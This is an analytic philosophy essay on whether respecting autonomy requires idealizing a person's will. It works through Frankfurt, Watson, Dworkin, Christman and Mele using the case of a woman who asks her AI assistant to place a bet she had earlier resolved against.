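# Whether respecting personal autonomy already requires idealizing a person's will

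## What does it mean to respect autonomy, and what would it mean to idealize a will?

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life. An autonomous person acts from reasons and desires that are her own, not merely from those that other people or outside pressures have instilled in her. The idea is central to medical ethics, liberal political theory and arguments about when the state may protect adults from themselves. The word combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thinks it plausible that people first applied the term to states and only later, as a political metaphor, to individuals.

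Comparing personal autonomy to political self-government is useful up to a point. When the people of a region demand autonomy, they deny that outsiders have any authority to rule them, and a person who says "that's for me to decide" makes the same denial on her own behalf. Self-government can also fail from within, as when a president signs whatever the army tells him to sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares this with a person controlled by her own urges, but notes that the president and the army are two parties, whereas the person is a single agent who has desires. We therefore need a theory to tell when a desire counts as hers and when it counts as an intrusion. Philosophers mostly agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why.

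Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, but personal autonomy extends to any part of life, including parts where no moral question arises. Personal autonomy is also usually distinguished from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting as she wants, while autonomy concerns whether those wants are independent and authentically hers.

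Most people who write about ethics hold that we owe some respect to a person's autonomy. The Belmont Report (1979), a US national commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects, defines this respect as giving weight to autonomous persons' "considered opinions and choices" and not obstructing their actions unless those actions clearly harm others. In medical ethics, the textbook chapter *Respect for Autonomy*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, refers to "respect for the autonomous choices of persons". The words "considered" and "autonomous" suggest that some of a person's choices qualify for respect and others may not, but neither word settles what a doctor should do when the same patient wants two incompatible things.

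Suppose that Nora told her AI assistant in spring that she wants to stop betting on sport, and tonight she asks it to place a bet. She is an adult, and nothing suggests that she is confused or that anyone is pressing her. Her betting may or may not be an addiction. A person's *actual preference* is what they want now, as shown by their choices (a revealed preference) or by what they say (a stated preference). Nora's is to place the bet. Would the assistant respect her autonomy by placing it?

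### Four senses of "autonomy"

The question is difficult partly because "autonomy" has several meanings. Feinberg lists four: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character derived from that condition, and the right to govern oneself within one's own sphere.

The capacity is, roughly, the ability to make rational choices. People have it to different degrees, but Feinberg, following the philosopher Daniel Wikler, argues that only a minimum matters for deciding who may run her own life. Someone with enough intelligence for a task is as competent to do it as a genius, whose extra ability is "simply an unused surplus". Nora is plainly above the minimum, unlike newborn infants and people in irreversible comas, who cannot make even foolish choices.

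The condition of autonomy is how far a person actually governs herself, and Feinberg admits that his sketch of it is untidy. It has twelve parts, including authenticity, integrity, self-control and initiative. It also depends on luck as well as character, since illness, poverty or brute force can take it from someone who has the full capacity for it. Authenticity matters most here. Feinberg describes a man who looks sickly in green and good in blue, but fills his wardrobe with green shirts because green is in fashion. The man's taste is not his own, because for Feinberg a person is authentic to the extent that he can and does examine his tastes and opinions and change them for reasons of his own. Nora may be failing at least in self-control tonight, since she is about to act against what she said in spring, if she meant it and still does.

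Some features of self-government don't deserve admiration, so the ideal of autonomy has to leave them out. Self-reliance can make a person useless to others, and self-control can become a kind of tyranny over oneself. Feinberg adds that even this ideal is only part of good character, because a selfish or cruel man may govern himself very well.

Autonomy can also mean a right, which Feinberg prefers to call *sovereignty*. It is the right to have the last word on matters that are one's own to decide, whether or not one decides well. He models it on the nation-state. A badly governed country keeps its independence, and a single foreign fishing boat in its waters infringes its sovereignty as surely as a squadron of jets over its capital, though less seriously. Likewise, a person's right of self-government "belongs equally to the wise and the foolish". The right requires the capacity but not much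 of the condition, so a person can hold it in full while governing herself poorly. If betting falls within Nora's own sphere, she has as much right to decide about it tonight as she had in spring.

John Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), distinguishes *basic autonomy* from *ideal autonomy*. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself. Ideal autonomy is the achievement of being as authentic and as free of manipulation and self-distortion as a person could be, and possibly nobody has reached it. Christman holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults who are not suffering from a debilitating pathology or living under oppression. Moral and legal responsibility, equal political standing, and protection against paternalism (interference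 with a person against her will for her own good) all depend on this status. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* describes the political problem with making the conditions for autonomy too demanding. Liberals hold that political power is justified only with the support of autonomous citizens, so if most citizens fail those conditions, no government could have the support it needs.

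A theory that denied Nora basic autonomy because she wavers over a habit would run into this problem, since nearly everybody wavers over some habit. It could instead claim only that her betting is not autonomous, even though she is autonomous in general. Christman notes that philosophers apply the word both to whole persons and to particular traits or activities. In his example, addicted smokers are autonomous in general, but some of them cannot control their smoking.

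Philosophers usually offer two kinds of conditions for autonomy. A *competence condition* requires that a person be able to reason, understand and control herself well enough to govern her own life. An *authenticity condition* requires that the desires she acts on be in some sense her own. A few writers require only competence, but the best-known accounts also require authenticity. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin focus on a person's attitudes toward her own desires, and Christman adds requirements about how she came to have those desires.

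In these accounts, Nora's desire to place a bet is a *first-order desire*, a desire to do or have something. She may also want to act on her desire to save the money instead. That would be a *second-order volition*, a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves her to act. *Endorsement* is a person's actual approval of a desire as one she wants to act on. What Nora said in spring is some evidence that she does not endorse the desire to bet, but she may have changed her mind since then, so the assistant cannot assume that she holds the same view tonight.

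### Three ways of looking past what a person wants now

Anyone who doesn't treat tonight's request as settling what Nora wills has to look at something else. There are at least three candidates, and people loosely use "idealize" for all of them.

*Selection* gives some of a person's actual attitudes more weight than others, without changing any of them. An assistant working this way would consider only Nora's existing desire to bet, her wish to be rid of the habit (if she still has that wish), and her view of which should win. It might learn these by asking her. It would then give one attitude more weight than another, perhaps because she endorses the first and not the second, without having to imagine a wiser Nora.

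A *counterfactual test* depends on how a person would regard a desire if she reflected on it with her values and most of her beliefs unchanged. Suppose Nora asked for the bet in the last minute before kick-off, without giving it any thought. The result depends on how she would regard that desire if she put the phone down and considered it for a quarter of an hour, with her present tastes, loyalties and probably inflated opinion of her team. Since she hasn't done this, whoever applies the test has to estimate the result, but the person they imagine is still recognizably Nora, only calmer.

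*Full idealization* replaces a person's actual attitudes with those she would have if fully informed and fully rational. The idealized Nora knows the true odds and the bookmaker's margin, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and can vividly imagine both the pleasure of winning and her bank balance in a year. Her preferences are the ones that count, and they may differ from the real Nora's on many things besides betting. Feinberg discusses a related idea in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, where to act autonomously is to act from principles that people would consent to as free and equal rational beings. Rawls is discussing moral principles rather than personal choices like Nora's, but Feinberg objects to the structure of the view. It implies that a man could count as acting autonomously while others compelled him against his will, so long as hypothetical, more rational people would have chosen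 what he was made to do.

These procedures can give different answers about the same bet. Suppose Nora stopped betting because she believed gambling was a sin, and she still believes it. Selection will count against the bet if her conviction outweighs her urge. The counterfactual test very probably will too, since fifteen minutes of thought wouldn't change her religion. Under full idealization, the answer depends on whether gambling really is a sin. If it isn't, a fully informed Nora would have dropped the belief and might see no harm in a small bet on a Saturday, so full idealization can end up supporting the actual preference it set aside.

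The resolution she made in spring might instead have faded, leaving her with no attitude for or against her desire to bet. Then there is no opposing attitude for selection to favor over the desire. Yet she might be dismayed by the desire if she reflected on it.

### The argument

The case for thinking that respect for autonomy already involves something of this kind starts from an attractive thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces it to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's work of the 1970s: a person's decisions are worth protecting from interference when they have roots in her values and commitments, and not when they run against them. People feel bound to let a woman follow a plan of life that they would never choose themselves. They feel less sure about honouring a decision that she makes out of weakness, against her own better judgment. Set out in steps, the argument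 runs:

1. To respect a person's autonomy is to respect her autonomous will.
2. A person's will is autonomous only if she endorses it or it would survive her reflection.
3. Her actual preferences do not settle whether she endorses it or whether it would survive.
4. So respecting her autonomy requires idealizing her will.

Step 3 is best read as a claim about Nora's preference for the bet itself. She could have that preference whether she approves of her desire to bet, hates it, or has never thought about it. The step may otherwise look odd, because Nora could tell the assistant that she thoroughly approves of her desire to bet, and that would be a stated attitude like any other.

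The conclusion is much less definite than it looks, since "idealizing" could mean any of the three procedures. Much depends on which half of step 2 one relies on. If autonomy requires that Nora actually endorse her desire, then respecting her autonomy may only require selecting among her actual attitudes, and step 4 amounts to advice that the assistant consider more of what she thinks than her latest request. If it is enough that the desire *would* survive reflection, then the argument involves a hypothetical Nora, and one has to say how much she differs from the real one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, philosophers disagree over whether the conditions for autonomy must actually hold when a person acts, or whether it is enough that they would hold in certain specified circumstances.

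Christman finds a similar ambiguity in Kantian accounts that ground moral obligation in a person's capacity to reflect. The relevant reflection might be what the actual person would think if she considered the matter, however unreasonably, or what a more reasonable version of her would think. In the second case, Christman points out in his encyclopedia entry, the obligations come from an idealized self, and the actual person has not literally imposed them on herself. Read in this second way, step 4 would direct the assistant to act on the preferences of someone Nora may never become.

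Step 1 moves from what autonomy is to what other people owe, though it can look like a definition. Step 2 concerns the condition of self-government, the second of Feinberg's senses of autonomy, but the duty not to interfere with a person might correspond instead to her right to govern herself. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), gives a reason for keeping the condition and the right together. He argues that the capacity, the ideal and the supposed right must all take their meaning from an account of the actual condition, just as we can't explain a right to X without first explaining X. Feinberg does not explicitly resist treating authenticity and self-determination as the core ideas, but he makes having the right depend only on threshold competence.

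The law on medical treatment raises a difficulty at the same point in the argument. Jonathan Pugh, in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020), asks whether a view that ties autonomy to rationality can fit with legal judgments that let a patient refuse treatment even if her reasons are irrational, unknown or nonexistent. Doctors who follow such a judgment defer to the patient without first establishing that her refusal would survive reflection. Someone who thought of Nora's bet in the same way could accept steps 2 and 3 and still hold that the assistant should place it because the decision is hers.

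## Do Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin idealize the will, or choose among a person's actual desires?

Step 2 of the argument was that a person's will is autonomous only if she endorses it or it would survive her reflection. This idea comes mostly from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), in which Harry Frankfurt asked what makes someone a person and what it means for a person's will to be free. Gary Watson reprinted the paper in *Free Will* (1982), beside his own 1975 paper criticizing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt did not explicitly offer an account of autonomy, but the literature on autonomy adopted his theory as a model of it. The theory was relevant because any explanation of self-government must say what makes an action or a state of mind a person's own, and T. M. Scanlon recalls in *Reasons and Passions* that Frankfurt's paper got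 philosophers asking that question again.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which people share with animals. A person has many of them at once and doesn't act on most of them. Frankfurt uses *will* only for the first-order desire that actually moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from what she intends, because a stronger desire may override a settled intention. If Nora places the bet, her will tonight is the desire to bet, whatever she resolved in spring.

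People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like. The physician wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. Frankfurt calls this a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, since the physician does not want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt thinks that being a person requires having some second-order volitions, and he calls a creature that has none a *wanton*. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

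Frankfurt then compares addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. He wants to take the drug and wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. By siding with that desire he makes it "more truly his own", so he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his, although the craving is literally his desire. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt denies that the willing addict's will is free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But he holds that this addict takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because the desire that moves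 him is also the one he wants to move him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy calls theories of this type "coherentist". On these theories, a person governs her action if her motive agrees with the attitudes that make up her own point of view. Those attitudes can come from anywhere and need not be especially rational or well informed. An addict who has no objection to his addiction is therefore autonomous when he acts on it. The same would hold for Nora if her betting were an addiction and she was glad of it.

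This looks like selection, and Frankfurt's 1971 paper supports that reading. He argues that a person who wants a certain desire to be her will must already have that desire, though he allows that there may be odd exceptions. A second-order volition can only promote a desire she already has, whereas full idealization might leave Nora with preferences she has never had.

He also requires very little of these volitions. They need not express a moral view, and people often form them without deliberating. A person may even be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming them. If Nora turned against betting because of a horoscope, her volition would have the same standing as if she had spent a week studying the bookmaker's margin. It would be strange for a theory about what a wiser Nora would want to accept volitions formed so carelessly.

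Frankfurt accepts, however, that people can be wrong about what they want. Desires can be unconscious, and people deceive themselves about them. He says this is as true of second-order desires as of first-order ones. Nora might say she is perfectly happy with her betting and be wrong. An assistant that doubted her would be looking for an attitude she already has. Working out what attitude she would have if she thought harder is a different task, though both go beyond what she says.

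Frankfurt's theory does contain one counterfactual, since a person's will is free only if she could have made some other first-order desire her will. But this condition concerns her power over her will, not what she would approve of on reflection. Frankfurt also doesn't require it for acting of one's own free will. The willing addict takes the drug of his own free will even though he couldn't have made another desire his will.

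We cannot use a person's second-order desires to choose among her first-order desires when the second-order desires themselves conflict. Suppose Nora wants to be someone who keeps her resolutions, but also wants to be someone who can join in her friends' Saturday bets without making a fuss. Frankfurt thinks that until she settles this conflict, she is in danger of having no second-order volition, and that in a severe case her will may operate "without [her] participation". He describes such a person as undecided, and does not settle the conflict for her by asking what she would decide if she thought it over.

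### What endorses the endorsement?

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Nora wants to bet, but she wants to be moved by her desire to save instead. Why should this second-order desire count as what she really wants, when it is just one more desire she has? If the reason is that she also wants to have it, the same question arises about that third-order desire, and so on. Watson objects that adding higher-order desires merely increases "the number of contenders".

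Frankfurt had anticipated this series of ever-higher desires. In 1971 he joked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from climbing it forever, then answered more seriously that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. For example, someone who wants without reservation to be driven by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise. Watson thought the reply failed either way. If a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go further up, stopping there is arbitrary. If it is something more, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, explains what makes a desire the person's own.

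Idealizing the will could stop the regress. If an endorsement had authority when it would survive complete and flawless reflection, no further endorsement would be needed. Frankfurt revised his theory several times over the following decades, but he kept looking for something in the actual person instead.

Frankfurt first revised his view in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he explained what makes a commitment decisive. Peeters (2016) reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt conceded his earlier wording was "terribly obscure" and compared evaluating one's desires to checking arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, and then check the check, but it is not arbitrary for him to stop if his results agree and he has no reason to expect a conflict. Likewise, a person has grounds to stop evaluating her desires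 when she finds no conflict or doubt. By then deciding, she makes the desire fully her own.

The definition of "decisive" that Christman quotes in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* does refer to a hypothetical inquiry. A person endorses a desire decisively if she does so without reservation, believing that "no further accurate inquiry" would require her to change her mind. But the definition requires only that she believe this, whether or not it is true. Nora can commit herself decisively to betting because she is sure that more thought would make no difference, even if ten minutes with her bank statements would change her mind. A counterfactual test, by contrast, would depend on whether she was right. Christman notices that Frankfurt might have meant to require that the endorsement be objectively reasonable, which would make rationality a condition of autonomy and the theory much more demanding.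 He objects that on the weaker reading, a hypnotist could implant both the endorsement and the confidence.

Frankfurt tried again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992). Identification now required that a person be *satisfied* with her higher-order desire, and he defined satisfaction as a state of her whole psychology that consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". Being satisfied doesn't require her to approve of anything or form any further attitude, so it adds no endorsement that would itself need endorsing, and the regress cannot start. Whether Nora has a tendency to change depends partly on what she would do if the occasion arose, so the account covers more than what is passing through her mind tonight, but it still considers only the tendencies she actually has.

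The weakness of this account is that people can, for bad reasons, lack any inclination to change. Peeters reports an objection from the philosopher David Velleman that a depressed person may be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense simply because depression has sapped his will. Peeters adds that such satisfaction comes close to the wanton's indifference. Frankfurt did say that the absence of restlessness must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", meaning that it must reflect some self-awareness, but Peeters doubts that he can explain this without returning to higher-order attitudes. The doubt seems reasonable. A theory based on what the depressed person would think after recovering would have no trouble with this case. Frankfurt could have adopted such a theory, and his acceptance of the harder problem is further evidence that he was not idealizing.

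By the time he gave his Tanner Lectures, published a year later as *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) had come to regard identification as ordinary. In his view, people mostly accept their own desires without noticing that they do. They may accept them in "weary resignation", and it does not matter how they came to have them. Because this acceptance is "simply the default condition", it is the rejection of a desire that needs explaining. In Frankfurt's example, a loving father finds himself with a sudden desire to kill his son. The desire is real and it horrifies him. Frankfurt denies that it gives the father any reason to kill his son, even the weak, outweighed reason that many philosophers would say he has. A bare desire does not give a person a reason, Frankfurt writes. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire or shut it out.

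This changes the verdict on Nora if her resolution has faded and she has no view at all about her desire to bet. Under the 1971 paper's account, she would be acting wantonly, as adults sometimes do without being wantons in general, and the desire would be neither the will she wants nor a will she wants to be without. Under the account in the later lectures, she has probably accepted the desire by default, which makes it hers. She might well be dismayed by her betting if she thought about it, but that doesn't count against the desire now under either account.

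The lectures also help with what Nora said in spring. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone who cares about a goal wants to go on wanting it, regards neglecting that desire as a lapse, and is disposed to refresh it when it weakens. If Nora cared about giving up betting and still does, there should be signs, such as deleting an app in June or feeling ashamed after a bet in August. If there are no such signs, the spring statement records something she used to want. Frankfurt gives no special authority to an earlier statement merely because she was calmer when she made it.

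In one footnote, Frankfurt considers going beyond a person's actual attitudes. He holds that things are important to a person only because of what she actually cares about, but she need not know about those things. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health. Likewise, the bookmaker's margin matters to Nora if she cares about her savings, even if she has never thought about it. The footnote then suggests that importance might also depend on what people would care about if they were "properly acquainted with it". Nora may have no interest in weekends without betting because she has not had one in years, and she might come to value them if she did. Selecting among her actual attitudes could not identify that value, because she doesn't hold it. Frankfurt declines to discuss whether his view needs the amendment. He says only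 that his theory could absorb it, and that what a person would care about would still be a "straightforwardly factual" matter. The amendment would add a counterfactual test, or something closer to full idealization if people had to be properly acquainted with everything. It also concerns what is important to a person, not which desires are her own, so it would not by itself change his account of identification.

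### Watson's values

Watson thought that Frankfurt drew the wrong division within the mind. Following Plato, he separated valuing a thing from merely desiring it. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, though neither sees anything to be said for doing it. Such desires can also last. Watson contrasts a celibate who thinks that sex has some value, though less than a life of abstinence, with a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by not acting on them. Someone may also, because of their upbringing, feel a strong aversion to divorce long after they have stopped believing it is wrong.

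Watson distinguishes a person's *valuational system*, which leads her to judge what is best for her to do, all things considered, from her *motivational system*, which is whatever in fact moves her. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on her values. On this view, Nora's bet is unfree if her urge moves her to make it against her own judgment about what is worth doing tonight. But Watson allows that appetites can shape what we value. We value a good dinner largely because we get hungry, and Nora might sincerely judge that a small bet is worth making because of the thrill it gives her.

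This gives Watson a different reply to the regress. He says people usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing before they ask anything about their own desires. If Nora judges that saving is best, she will normally also want her desire to save to prevail, but this second-order volition follows from her judgment and gets its authority from it. She can question any one of her values, but only by relying on others, and if she disowned them all at once, she would have no point of view left from which to do it. Her values therefore don't need the approval of a higher set. This leaves open whether a person's judgment deserves such authority over her desires, and Watson concedes in his 1982 introduction that brainwashing is as much a difficulty for his theory as for Frankfurt's.

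The two theories will usually agree about Nora, because people tend to want to act on their best judgment. They disagree if she thinks the bet is a waste of money but is entirely happy for the desire to move her to act. Frankfurt would regard the desire as fully hers, while Watson would say she is about to do something she doesn't think worth doing.

Watson and Frankfurt also differ over hypotheticals, which only Watson needs. He explains a person's values as the principles and ends that she articulates "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as defining a good and defensible life. He specifies a cool moment because desires can temporarily colour a person's judgment. Five minutes before kick-off, Nora may honestly say that the bet is worth making, though she would have denied it at lunchtime and will deny it tomorrow. For Watson, the judgment she makes under the influence of the urge is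 a poor guide to what she values. If she has recently spoken her mind in a calm moment, that can settle the matter without a hypothetical. But Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have an articulate conception of the good, so he will often have to rely on what a person *would* say if she were calm and honest with herself. This counterfactual test is mild, since it gives Nora no new information and doesn't change her values. Watson escapes the regress more easily than Frankfurt, but his need for this test is one drawback of his approach.

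### Dworkin's two accounts

Gerald Dworkin was writing about autonomy from the start. In the 1970s he developed a view close to Frankfurt's, which took a mature form in *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin 1981). On this view, a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and "assimilates them to himself", and the process of identification must meet certain procedural constraints. Christman explains in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* that identifying with a desire, in this sense, means reflecting critically on it and approving of having it. Frankfurt's condition is slightly different, because he requires that the person want the desire to move her. Nora might approve of *having* her desire to bet, since it makes football more exciting, and still not want to act on it tonight.

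This half of Dworkin's formula is also a way of selecting among actual desires, because it depends on whether Nora has in fact thought about her desire and approved of it. If she asks for a bet at the last minute and has never examined her desire to make it, she has not identified with that desire, even if she would have approved of it had she stopped to think.

The other half is *procedural independence*. In the passage that Christman quotes, Dworkin says that no influence on the person's identification may make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Spelling this out requires separating the influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. Hypnosis presumably subverts them, and a good education improves them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats Frankfurt's approach as a structural response to the regress and Dworkin's as a procedural one. Frankfurt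 looks for an arrangement of present attitudes that needs no further approval, while Dworkin looks to the process behind the approval.

Irving Thalberg argued that requiring procedural independence only restarts the regress. If an act of identification must itself be autonomous, the person must identify with it by a further act, which must also be procedurally independent, and so on. Christman presents this in his survey as one of the most serious objections to the view. But it works only if a process becomes independent through another act of identification. Dworkin's wording suggests that the absence of certain influences is enough, in which case no further act is needed. The more pressing difficulty is that he still has to explain which influences undermine independence.

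Whether the condition brings in a hypothetical person depends on how one fills that gap. Suppose Nora approves of her betting after months of messages from a bookmaker, written to catch her when she is tired. One could list the influences that subvert judgment and check whether any of them had affected her, which would test only her actual past. Or one could say that the messages subverted her judgment if she would have reflected better without them. This second test requires a counterfactual and a standard of good reflection, but it only decides whether her actual approval counts. If it doesn't count, Dworkin's formula puts nothing in its place. Someone who still wanted to act on Nora's autonomous will would have to estimate what she would have approved of without the bookmaker's messages, and only then would a hypothetical Nora's approval replace the actual Nora's.

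Dworkin later stopped requiring that an autonomous person identify with her desires. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he describes autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect critically on her first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of her higher-order preferences and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he made the change partly in response to objections, and instead required that a person be able to *raise the question* of whether she identifies with her desires.

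In a survey published the same year, Christman shows why identification was hard to defend. Merely acknowledging a desire as one's own is too weak a condition for autonomy, since Nora can admit with regret that she has always been a gambler, and an addict could say much the same. Requiring approval of the desire is too strong, because then nobody could autonomously have a desire that she disapproved of. To be autonomous, Christman writes, "I would have to be perfect (in my own eyes)." Identification also fits poorly with Dworkin's description of autonomy as a "global" concept, one that applies to whole persons and their lives, because a person can identify with a desire on Tuesday and disown it by Thursday.

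Treating autonomy as identification has another awkward consequence, which the willing addict illustrates. If Nora's betting is not autonomous because she disapproves of it, she can become autonomous either by stopping or by no longer minding. Talking herself out of her resolution would make her exactly as autonomous as keeping it. Treating autonomy as a capacity avoids this problem, because making peace with betting does not make Nora any more able to examine her desires.

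But if autonomy is a capacity, it no longer separates the desires that are Nora's own from those that intrude on her. She can step back tonight and ask whether she wants to act on this urge, so she is autonomous whether her answer is yes or no, and even if she doesn't ask. On this account step 2 of the argument is false, because the autonomy of her will doesn't depend on whether she endorses it or whether it would survive her reflection. Dworkin's later view therefore involves neither selection nor idealization. It is closer to Feinberg's first sense of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, than to the condition of actually doing so.

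It may still distinguish among desires, because the capacity includes being able to do something about a desire that one rejects. If Nora's urge to bet were so strong that nothing she concluded could affect it, she would seem to lack the capacity where betting is concerned. This relies on a counterfactual, whether the desire would yield if she turned against it, but that again concerns her power rather than what she would conclude. The result also differs from Frankfurt's, since he regards the addict who loves his craving as acting of his own free will, but not the addict who hates it. If what matters is the ability to change, the two are in the same position, since neither could get rid of the craving by rejecting it.

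Nora's assistant would need to find out different things under the two views. On Frankfurt's view, it would need to know which desire she wants to act on tonight. It could reasonably ask her, while keeping in mind that the urge might be shaping her answer. On Dworkin's later view, it would need to know whether she is able to consider the question, and it could help by reminding her of what she said in spring and giving her a moment to think. If she thinks it over and says that she remembers and wants the bet anyway, an assistant following Dworkin would no longer have a reason based on her autonomy to refuse. One following Frankfurt would have such a reason only if it had grounds to believe that, even as she said this, she wanted to act on the other desire.

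## Does asking how a desire was formed bring in a hypothetical self?

An assistant that followed Frankfurt, or Dworkin's later view, would have no reason to ask where Nora's attitudes came from. But suppose the bookmaker's messages have both given her the habit of betting and led her to approve of it. She wants to bet, she wants that desire to move her, and she will calmly say so. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, describes people like this as manipulated "all the way down". The manipulation has shaped the higher-order desires that Frankfurt relies on to assess her other desires.

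Requiring all of a person's attitudes to fit together doesn't solve the problem, because thorough conditioning can make them fit. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that brainwashers could direct someone's whole life, and that she might keep developing it along their lines as long as nobody interfered. Killmister retells Alfred Mele's well-known example of the same problem. Ann, a philosopher, works very long hours, has given up her outside interests, and wants to live this way. Her colleague Beth prefers a more rounded life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone secretly alter Beth's brain until her values are identical to Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and just as enthusiastically.

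A theory that considers only what is in the two women's minds today must give the same verdict on both. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Frankfurt appears willing to accept this. Mele thinks that Beth is no longer autonomous, and it is hard to disagree. One could explain why by pointing to what the dean actually did to her, or by asking what she would think of her new values if she knew where they came from. Only the second explanation involves a hypothetical Beth, and it is closer to the one Christman developed.

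### Christman's conditions of 1991

*Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman 1991) begins with a woman whose culture has taught her that wives should be humble and subservient, however unhappy this makes them. She moves to a society that offers women many opportunities, but ignores them all. Her husband abuses her and tells her that she can leave whenever she likes, but she wants to stay. Nothing restrains her except her own desires. Christman thinks the way she acquired those desires makes her unfree, because her upbringing did not let her weigh them against reasonable alternatives.

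He then gives four conditions under which a person is autonomous relative to a desire:

1. She was in a position to reflect on the processes by which the desire developed.
2. She did not resist its development when she attended to those processes, or she would not have resisted it if she had attended to them.
3. Her lack of resistance did not (or would not) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to them.
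4. The judgments involved in this reflection, and the desires that result, are minimally rational for her.

The second half of condition 2 brings in a hypothetical self. People rarely watch their own tastes develop, so most cases will depend on this half. Nora probably paid no attention as betting became part of her Saturdays, so we have to ask whether she would have tried to stop it if she had noticed how it was happening. Christman allows any description of the process that she could understand, even an incomplete one, as long as it doesn't patently conflict with a true and deeper one.

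Condition 3 rules out the influence of drugs, emotional stress and anything else known to cloud a person's normal ability to reflect. It also stops the regress of endorsements, because it requires only that these factors be absent. Ian Jennings's thesis on autonomy (1996) applies Christman's conditions to a cult member who thinks falling under her leader's influence was an excellent way to acquire her beliefs. Her approval counts only if it is self-aware and minimally rational, and Jennings thinks this excludes people whom a cult has manipulated into approving.

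Condition 4 requires only very modest rationality. A person must not act on manifestly inconsistent beliefs or desires, but her beliefs need not be true or even well supported. Christman hesitates to require good evidence because evidence comes in degrees, so a better-informed action would always be freer and any line between free and unfree actions would look arbitrary. He firmly rejects a requirement that the person have correct values, since a confirmed egoist with consistent beliefs, whom nobody has deceived or manipulated, seems perfectly free. Jennings quotes his worry that self-government would otherwise become indistinguishable from being "simply, smart". Nora's inflated opinion of her team therefore doesn't count against her. The hypothetical Nora who watches her habit develop knows more about that process than the real Nora does, but she knows no more about football.

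### Mele's objection and his alternative

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, objected that a desire can develop autonomously and then escape a person's control. In his example, as Weimer describes it, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to experience addiction directly. She succeeds, then realizes the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought. She judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she no longer can. She had no objection to how the desire developed, but she is plainly not governing herself in continuing to have it.

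Mele therefore proposed a further necessary condition. Someone who cannot shed a desire possesses it autonomously only if she does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Christman partly agreed. Mele reports that Christman wanted his own rationality condition to apply to the person's present state as well as to the desire's development.

Mele went on to develop an alternative to Christman's account, in which an attitude is not autonomous if it is *compelled*. As Killmister sets it out, a person's attitude is compelled if an outside force instilled it by bypassing her capacity for critical reflection, she did not arrange this herself, and she is practically unable to get rid of it. She must also have no other attitudes, now or earlier, that would support her endorsing it, unless those too are compelled. Beth's devotion to philosophy meets this description and Ann's presumably does not. Mele's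 test relies on what actually happened to Beth, what else she has valued and what she is able to change, so nobody has to work out how she would react to the news about the dean.

Asking how a desire was formed does not by itself bring in a hypothetical self. But Killmister finds a serious difficulty in Mele's approach. Adults instil respect for evidence in children who are too young to assess the reasons for it, and those children grow up unable to shed it. They may endorse it later, but only by using the same habits of reasoning. On Mele's definition, an attitude that autonomy requires would therefore be compelled. The objection seems right, at least against the definition as Killmister states it. One could try to list the acceptable ways of shaping a child, but it is also natural to ask whether the grown child minds, and that question leads back to Christman's view.

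### The revolutionary who forgot

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) mentioned two remaining problems with his own view. First, irrelevant accidents could affect what a person would do in a hypothetical situation. Second, a person may feel quite differently about a trait and about its origins. Christman says that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the methods of the "crotchety old teacher" who taught him. If he would have resisted those lessons, the 1991 conditions count against his desire to play, though that desire may be as much his own as anything about him.

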